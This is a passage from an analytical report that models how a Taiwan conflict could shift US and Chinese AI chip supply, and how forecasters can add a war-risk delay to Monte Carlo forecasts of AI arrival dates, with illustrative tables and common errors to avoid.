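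These limits ease over time. Epoch AI projects that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, could make around 1 million H100e in 2028. With very optimistic assumptions about memory production, it could make 12–18 million in 2030. In peacetime, that would still be far below Nvidia's output, which Epoch AI expects to approach 100 million in 2028. But if a war held Nvidia to a tenth of its 2028 output, Huawei alone might make more AI compute than Nvidia by 2030.

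H100e may also overstate what Chinese chips can do. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete the training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes this kind of problem as a cost penalty that Chinese developers would accept if they couldn't get Western chips.

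### The case that China would gain

Chris McGuire, a former US official, points out in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that American and Chinese AI chips come from separate manufacturing systems. The economics firm Chmura reports that as of January 2026, 94% of US imports of graphics processing units (the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) came from Taiwan. A war that closed Taiwan's fabs would therefore stop most production of American AI chips but leave the Chinese chipmaker SMIC running.

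*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* adds that Chinese production would be hard to stop without bombing the fabs. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns that China could become independent of Taiwan's fabs much sooner than the United States does.

The argument is weaker if Chinese fabs can't keep expanding. They rely on foreign machines, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands could stop selling spare parts and sending engineers. China's earlier purchases of equipment would help for a while. Hindustan Times attributes SMIC's slow expansion largely to its difficulty getting advanced tools, and a war would probably lead the allies to tighten their restrictions.

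China's wider economy would also suffer more than America's. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks. A 2022 industry report described by Finviz estimated that a blockade could cut output by 16% in China and 11% in the United States. Such losses might leave less money for data centers, although a government at war could prioritize AI chips over almost everything else. According to the RAND study, the countries best able to withstand the loss of Taiwan's chips have the advantage in strategic competition. By that test, the United States looks stronger in the economy as a whole, but China seems to have the advantage in new AI chips.

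### The case that the United States would keep its lead

The United States would start the war with a much larger stock of AI chips, which would keep working. China would also lose most of its foreign supply. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027. Hindustan Times reports an Institute for Progress estimate that China gets nearly a quarter of its supply by renting abroad and another fifth through smuggling.

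The chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are the easiest to cut off. An American order could end a Chinese company's access to a data center in Malaysia on the first day of a war, while a smuggled chip in Shanghai would keep working. If rented chips made up a quarter of the compute available to Chinese developers, such an order would cut their compute by a quarter immediately, before any loss of chip production mattered.

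Washington has already started to limit Chinese companies' access to computing power abroad without a war. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access that applies to data centers anywhere in the world. Chip sellers need a license if they know that a data center will give a company with a Chinese parent more than a set amount of computing power. That threshold works out to about 760 H100s, based on the figure in The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where the government sees a high risk of diversion to China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

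If the rule works, Chinese developers will lose less compute in a war, because they will already have lost most of the compute they rent. A forecaster should count that loss only in the baseline. But Hindustan Times reports that middlemen may get around the rule by leasing in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

Legal sales matter less now. The United States allows sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, but Beijing has in effect blocked them to help its own chipmakers. Chinese companies did buy more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI this year, according to 80,000 Hours, and a war would presumably end that trade.

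Chinese developers could also lose access to American models. 80,000 Hours reports that China's best models are about six and a half months behind the best American ones, while China's compute disadvantage alone would suggest a gap of about 13 months. Much of the difference comes from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. If a war led American companies to shut out Chinese users completely, the gap could widen toward 13 months even if China kept all its chips. Chinese companies would also have less to copy if the shortage slowed the American labs.

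### An illustration of the balance

Suppose the American stock is 1 when a war begins and grows by 0.12 a year, a tenth of the 1.2 it would normally have added in the first year. The Chinese stock starts at 0.06, and China adds 0.04 in the first year and doubles its production every year after that. These numbers are illustrative, but the starting ratio is close to 80,000 Hours' 16 to 1, and Chinese production starts at about 3% of normal American production.

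| End of year | American stock, halt continues | American stock, production restarts after two years | Chinese stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 2.44 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.48 | 5.08 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 10.89 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 1.72 | 23.67 | 2.58 |

China makes more chips than the United States from the third year, but its stock doesn't pass the American stock until the sixth. If American production restarts at its old pace after two years and then grows 2.2x a year, China stays well behind.

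China would stay behind, but a war would shrink the American lead in compute. After two years, the American stock would be seven times China's, whereas without a war it would have been 27 times China's (4.84 against 0.18). The lead would stay smaller for years after the fabs reopened.

The crossing date depends mainly on how fast Chinese production grows and how long the American halt lasts:

| Change to the illustration | When China passes the American stock |
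|---|---|
| None | Sixth year |
| Chinese production grows 1.5x a year | Eighth year |
| Chinese production grows 3x a year | Fourth year |
| Chinese production starts at 0.025 because it has no foreign memory | Seventh year |
| Chinese stock starts at 0.14, to match the shares by location | Sixth year |
| American producers add 0.24 a year, twice as much | Sixth year |
| American production restarts after two years | Never, at these growth rates |

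The size of China's stock at the start hardly matters, so a forecaster can leave it uncertain between 5% and 10%. Whether China could keep doubling its output without foreign machines and parts matters more. Even if it could, the United States would lose its lead only after five years without Taiwan's chips or new fabs to replace them. If a war left Taiwan's fabs standing, the middle estimates are that production would return to its old level in four years. If the fabs were destroyed, the estimate is seven years, which is long enough for China to pass the United States if the new fabs abroad opened only near the end of that period.

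### A simulation inside the AI 2027 scenario

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a 2025 LessWrong post, models a 12- to 18-fold cut in American chip supply. It is a rare attempt to simulate both the United States and China, which it represents with AI 2027's fictional companies OpenBrain and DeepCent. OpenBrain starts with about nine times as much compute as DeepCent. DeepCent's compute grows 5x a year throughout, and each company gets 2.5 times as much compute when its government merges it with its rivals. In most runs, China steals OpenBrain's model Agent-2 in January 2027, which brings DeepCent level with OpenBrain.

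If progress depends on the square root of compute, an invasion in March 2026 cuts the American lead to three months, and one in November 2026 cuts it to eight months. Without the theft, the United States keeps a comfortable lead. If progress is proportional to compute, the two companies finish at about the same time. The post treats a short lead as dangerous because it would leave the United States too little time to slow down and make its AI safe.

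LessWrong readers heavily downvoted the post, and its author later called the assumption of permanent 5x growth flawed. The post says an invasion would force both countries to rely on their own chips, but its code reduces only the American supply. The 5x rate comes from AI 2027, whose Chinese total included smuggled and legally purchased foreign chips, most of which a war would cut off.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. By the post's formulas, DeepCent's compute passes OpenBrain's about 13 months after a November 2026 invasion, compared with more than five years in the illustration above. In the post, DeepCent starts the war with a fifth of OpenBrain's compute instead of 6%, and its growth is much faster than doubling. Both of the post's invasion dates have now passed without a war, so the simulation is mainly useful as a template, with code that could be rerun using later dates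 and a Chinese growth rate based on domestic production.

### American companies

A chip shortage would favor companies that own their chips over companies that rent them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The five largest owners hold 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Renting works while the supply of compute grows quickly. A developer that has 10% of the world's compute and wants four times as much a year later needs 18% of the total if the world's stock grows 2.2x over that year. If chip production falls by 90%, the stock grows by only 12%, and the same developer needs 36%. Most of that compute would have to come from other customers, at whatever price the owners asked.

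Companies that rent out chips might also want to use them themselves. Google and Meta build their own leading models, and Google could let rental contracts expire and move the chips to its own research. How much this would hurt a rival depends on when its contracts end, which companies rarely publish. A developer with several years left on its contracts would keep its rented chips for most of a two-year halt in chip supply.

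Companies that design their own chips, such as Google and Amazon, would still be exposed to a Taiwan conflict because TSMC makes those chips. The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* lists Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Broadcom as companies with no manufacturer other than TSMC that can make advanced chips at the scale they need.

A few companies have begun to arrange alternatives, and Jacobs describes the main deals:

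- Nvidia has committed to buying chips from TSMC's Arizona fabs. It also agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel and work with it on AI chips.
- Apple is a key customer for the Arizona fabs.
- Tesla is the first major customer for Samsung's new factory in Taylor, Texas.

These deals offer less protection than they seem to. Nvidia's investment in Intel and their work together don't commit Intel to manufacturing Nvidia's main processors. Apple would compete with Nvidia for wafers made in Arizona, and until AI chips can be packaged there, those wafers would be of little use to either company's data centers. Tesla's arrangement might indirectly help SpaceX, which owns the Colossus 2 data center and is also run by Elon Musk, but only if Tesla's chips suited large AI models or Samsung had capacity to spare.

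OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list. They would get chips from Arizona only through Nvidia or a cloud company, so companies with their own chips, cash and manufacturing contracts would probably gain on them in a long halt. The US government could reverse this by assigning compute to whichever developer it considered most important.

### Chinese companies, and pooling

A chip shortage would also affect Chinese companies unevenly. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times, and are first in line for the best domestic ones. Alibaba also designs its own chips. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai have no other business to fund them through a long shortage, and they have to keep releasing new models to raise money. A war could leave China with roughly the same compute but fewer companies able to use it.

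A national shortage of compute might not slow China's best developer. The CSIS paper *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that a country's total compute matters less than whether it can concentrate enough in one laboratory. It predicts that Beijing will do this, partly through a national computing network that began in 2022.

Recent estimates support the idea that concentrating China's chips in one developer could make a large difference. Chinese companies owned about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, which is about as many as OpenAI was using. Giving them all to one developer is unrealistic, because the chips are in many places, are of different types and already have other users. But a developer with even half of them would have been a serious challenge to most American companies.

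A production halt in Taiwan would make pooling chips more effective for China, because American developers' lead would stop growing. In the illustration, a company with 15% of the American stock would have about 0.19 after two years of war, roughly as much as all of China. The United States could respond by pooling its own chips, of which it has far more.

### Attacks on other fabs

The war might also damage fabs outside Taiwan. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that the United States might bomb Chinese fabs, especially if China had bombed TSMC's, and that China might disable American fabs with cyberattacks. If both sides succeeded, there might be nobody left making advanced chips, and the larger American stock of chips could be decisive.

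In the illustration, if China stopped all remaining American production, it would pass the American stock in the fifth year instead of the sixth. If the United States stopped Chinese production, China would never pass the American stock, and the American lead would grow from about 17 to 1 at the start of the war to about 27 to 1 after five years. The United States therefore has more to gain from attacking fabs, at least in a long war, though attacking the Chinese mainland would risk nuclear escalation. China would gain more from attacking data centers, because America's advantage is in chips already installed.

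A forecaster who includes these attacks should lower production in both countries together, since one attack would probably provoke another. In runs where the war spreads, the forecaster should also lower production at South Korean and Japanese fabs.

### A settlement that shares Taiwan's output

The fabs could also survive and become part of a bargain if China used a blockade or seized outlying islands to win concessions. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that the United States might accept such a bargain quite readily if its leaders didn't think AI would decide the balance of power.

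Suppose the fabs in the illustration reopen after two years at their old pace, and a settlement gives China a quarter of their output. At the end of the fourth year, the American stock would be 4.12 and the Chinese stock 1.62, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Without the settlement, the ratio would be nearly 8 to 1. The world would have the same number of chips in both cases, so a forecast based on total compute would not show the difference.

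Looser export controls alone could have a similar effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would have given it more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. A short blockade that ended in a deal allowing such sales could therefore help Chinese developers more than a long war in which both countries lost access to Taiwan's fabs.

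## Adding the disruption to an arrival forecast

A conflict delays AI only if it starts before the AI arrives, and nobody knows either date. A forecaster can handle this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with inputs drawn at random. Each run is one possible future:

1. Draw an arrival date from the baseline forecast, which assumes no disruption.
2. Draw a date for the conflict. If the yearly risk is 3%, the conflict starts ln(U) / ln(0.97) years from now, where U is a random number between 0 and 1.
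3. If the conflict starts after the arrival date, keep that date and go to the next run.
4. Otherwise, draw the type of conflict, the production lost, and the recovery time.
5. Convert these into an arrival delay and add it to the baseline date.
6. Repeat about 10,000 times and sort the resulting dates.

Here are four runs with illustrative draws, in years from now:

| Baseline arrival | U | Conflict starts | Type of conflict | Delay | Final arrival |
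|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 0.60 | 16.8 | Not needed | 0 | 6.0 |
| 10.0 | 0.90 | 3.5 | Blockade | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| 14.0 | 0.80 | 7.3 | Invasion, fabs left standing | 1.5 | 15.5 |
| 25.0 | 0.30 | 39.5 | Not needed | 0 | 25.0 |

The draws in step 4 should be linked. A conflict that destroys the fabs takes longest to recover from, so drawing damage and recovery time separately would produce some one-month quarantines with eight-year recoveries.

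*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* leaves out step 2. Its code fixes the month of the invasion, so its results describe AI progress given an invasion in that month. Drawing the month at random, and skipping the invasion when AI arrives first, would turn the code into a forecast.

A forecaster can take baseline dates from a published forecast, but the results may need adjusting. *Monte Carlo analysis*, which reports results from an older version of Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, put the earliest 1% of AGI dates before spring 2025. A forecaster reusing those results should drop every run whose AGI date has already passed. The same analysis gave an 89% chance of full economic automation before 2100, so the other 11% of runs have no date to add a delay to. Those runs still count toward percentages, but a mean can't be calculated with them included.

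Forecasters already commonly adjust simulated runs one at a time. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project describes how Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, limited the time between automated coding and AI that matches top human experts. For each run, he drew a limit of two, five or ten years, or no limit. A conflict delay would fit into the same kind of code.

### Two forecasters

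Suppose two forecasters both accept a 3% yearly risk of a conflict that delays AI by two years. One expects AI in exactly three years and the other in exactly ten.

| Baseline arrival | Chance that conflict comes first | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 − 0.97³ = 9% | 0.09 × 2 = 0.2 years |
| 10 years | 1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26% | 0.26 × 2 = 0.5 years |

They agree completely about Taiwan, but the same war risk costs the ten-year forecaster three times as much delay.

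The two-year delay is longer than the 1.2 to 1.5 years estimated for the worked example, so these averages are somewhat high. They also assume that a war starting a month before arrival delays AI as much as one starting years earlier. In the worked example, AI that was due 1.2 years after the war began arrived only 0.7 years late, because developers still had their existing chips. If the delay is instead half the time between the start of the war and the baseline arrival date, up to two years, the average delay falls from 0.17 to 0.07 years for the three-year forecaster and from 0.53 to 0.43 for the ten-year forecaster. The flat two-year delay is therefore a reasonable approximation for long timelines but not for short ones.

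The adjustment is tiny for the shortest current forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. If such a system is a year away, a 3% risk of a two-year delay adds about three weeks on average. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under. Such disagreements about the speed of AI progress affect a 2027 forecast far more than the risk of a Taiwan conflict does.

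### The median and the tail

When every run in a forecast has the same baseline date, a war risk leaves the median unchanged. For the ten-year forecaster, 74% of runs still arrive in year 10 and 26% arrive in year 12, so the middle run is in year 10. The mean rises to 10.5 years and the 90th percentile to 12.

Real forecasts are spread over many years, with a long tail of late dates. The AI Futures Project says its uncertainty spans more years in that tail partly because it projects slower growth in compute and human labor further ahead. To imitate this shape, suppose the logarithm of the arrival time follows a bell curve, with the 90th percentile about 2.5 times as far away as the median. The table gives arrival times in years from now, for the same risk and a flat two-year delay.

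| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year median, no conflict | 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Three-year median, with conflict risk | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| Ten-year median, no conflict | 4.1 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 24.5 |
| Ten-year median, with conflict risk | 4.2 | 10.5 | 13.4 | 25.6 |

Late arrival dates move the most because a war has had more time to start before them. In the ten-year forecast, a conflict starts before arrival in 12% of the runs that would have arrived around year 4, 26% of those around year 10, and 53% of those around year 24. The median moves by half a year, which is small compared with the roughly 20 years that the forecast's middle 80% already covers.

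Random noise could easily hide a shift this small if the two versions use separate random numbers. The mean of a forecast as wide as the ten-year one typically varies by about 0.3 years from one set of 1,000 runs to the next. Using the same baseline draws for both versions removes most of this noise from the comparison, because they then differ only in the conflict.

### The chance of arrival by a given year

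Many forecasts give the chance that AI arrives by some year. A two-year delay changes that chance only in runs that would have arrived in the last two years before the deadline:

fall in the chance = share of runs due in the last two years × chance that conflict comes first in those runs

For the spread-out ten-year forecast, arrival is due in years 8 to 10 in 12.5% of runs, and a conflict comes first in 24% of those. This lowers the chance of arrival by year 10 from 50% to 47%. For the three-year forecast, arrival is due in the last two years in 44% of runs, but a conflict comes first in only 6% of those. The chance of arrival by year 3 also falls from 50% to 47%.

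The fall is much larger if the forecast is concentrated just before the deadline. A forecaster who was certain that AI would come in years 8 to 10 would have to lower the chance of arrival by year 10 from 100% to 76%, but the chance of arrival by year 13 would stay at 100%. A forecaster should therefore avoid summarizing the effect of a war with a single deadline, unless a decision depends on that deadline.

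A war would hardly affect Halstead's forecast for 2035. The AI Futures Project's model gave him a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. If the 20 points between those dates were spread evenly, 8 of them would fall in 2033 and 2034. In about a fifth of those cases, a conflict would come before automated coding, and a two-year delay would push it past January 2035. This would lower the 2035 figure by one or two points. Halstead cut both figures by ten points because he found the model overconfident, which is several times larger than this war adjustment.

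### Common errors

The simplest error is to apply the delay to every run. In the ten-year forecast, this moves the median to 12 years instead of 10.5. The error is clearest at the 10th percentile, which also moves by two years even though a war has had little time to happen by then. A less obvious error is to apply the delay whenever a conflict occurs in the simulation, even if the AI has already arrived. In a 30-year simulation, this delays 60% of runs instead of 30%, and it delays runs with early arrival dates as often as those with late ones.

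Adding the average delay of 0.6 years to every run of the same forecast gives the right mean and nearly the right median, but it moves the early dates too much and the late ones too little. No run includes the two-year delay that the forecaster expects a war to cause.

Counting every conflict as a loss of the fabs makes the share of delayed runs too high. If the ten-year forecaster used the 12% yearly rate that Metaculus forecasters imply for a blockade, and gave every blockade a two-year delay, a blockade would come before AI arrived in 72% of runs and the average delay would be 1.4 years. However, a model that counted only major battles would leave out some disruptions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect that retaliatory sanctions would shut down most AI chip production even if an invasion didn't start a wider war. The simulation should therefore sample interruptions to chip supply instead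 of military events.

Forecasters can also count lost investment twice if they lower baseline growth to allow for a war-related recession when the delay already includes slower spending after a war. To catch this, they can check that runs with no conflict before AGI keep exactly their baseline dates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 10% chance of a depression over 20 years, based on one every 200 years, and a 50% chance that a depression would delay AGI past their deadline. A simulation can reasonably add random depressions at that rate, but if it also triggers one after every Taiwan war, the average delay in the conflict runs will exceed the two years the forecaster entered.

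The forecast for a peaceful world is the full set of baseline dates from step 1. It is also a mistake to use only the runs in which no conflict came before AI, because in most of them AI arrived early, before a war had much chance to start. In the ten-year forecast, the median of those runs is about 8.6 years, which wrongly suggests that peace speeds up AI.

The last error doesn't show in the output, because a median of 2037 looks the same whether or not it allows for war. A reader who guesses wrong may adjust for a risk that the forecast already includes. The AI Futures Project had a similar problem. Its supplementary materials implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of its forecasters were leaving them out. It corrected the materials in August 2026.

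### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time for the two forecasters with exact arrival dates. The ranges are illustrative.

| Input | Range | Average delay, arrival in 3 years | Average delay, arrival in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | 3% risk, two-year delay | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Yearly risk | 1% to 6% | 0.06 to 0.34 | 0.19 to 0.92 |
| Delay | 1 to 3 years | 0.09 to 0.26 | 0.26 to 0.79 |
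| Baseline arrival date | 2 to 5 years, or 6 to 15 years | 0.12 to 0.28 | 0.33 to 0.73 |
| Timing of the risk | Peak in 2027, or low in 2027 and higher later | 0.15 to 0.22 | 0.42 to 0.56 |

The yearly risk matters most for both forecasters, mainly because it is more uncertain than the delay. Doubling the delay doubles the result, and doubling the risk nearly doubles it. Published odds of an invasion differ by a factor of two, and estimating the share of invasions that would stop the fabs adds more uncertainty. Better evidence on that share would improve the adjustment more than a more detailed model of recovery.

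If the risk peaks in 2027, the average delay is longer for the three-year forecaster, because more of the risk comes before arrival, and shorter for the ten-year forecaster, because the risk in later years is smaller.

The table holds the other inputs fixed, which hides any interactions between them. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a better method for its own model, varying one input while drawing all the others at random. The two inputs that delay its median date most are how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how slowly AI takes over research tasks, neither of which is related to Taiwan. For a ten-year forecast, even a 6% risk adds less than a year on average, while moving the baseline from 6 to 15 years delays arrival by nine years, so a forecaster with limited time should work on the baseline first.

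### Reporting both versions

A forecaster should publish the forecast with and without the conflict, along with the assumptions that separate them. For the spread-out ten-year forecast, counting from the end of 2026, a model sentence would be:

If nothing interrupts chip production in Taiwan, the median arrival date is the end of 2036. Adding a 3% yearly risk of a conflict that delays arrival by two years moves the median to mid-2037 and lowers the chance of arrival by the end of 2036 from 50% to 47%.

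General conditions leave it unclear whether a forecast assumes peace. For example, Lifland and colleagues state that their 2027 forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The AI Futures Project's earlier condition about technical feasibility has the same problem. The ambiguity hardly matters for a forecast one year out, but it would for a forecast for the 2030s.

Stating the risk and the delay also lets readers substitute their own estimates. Someone who accepts the ten-year baseline but puts the yearly risk at 6% would get a median about a year after the peacetime date instead of half a year.
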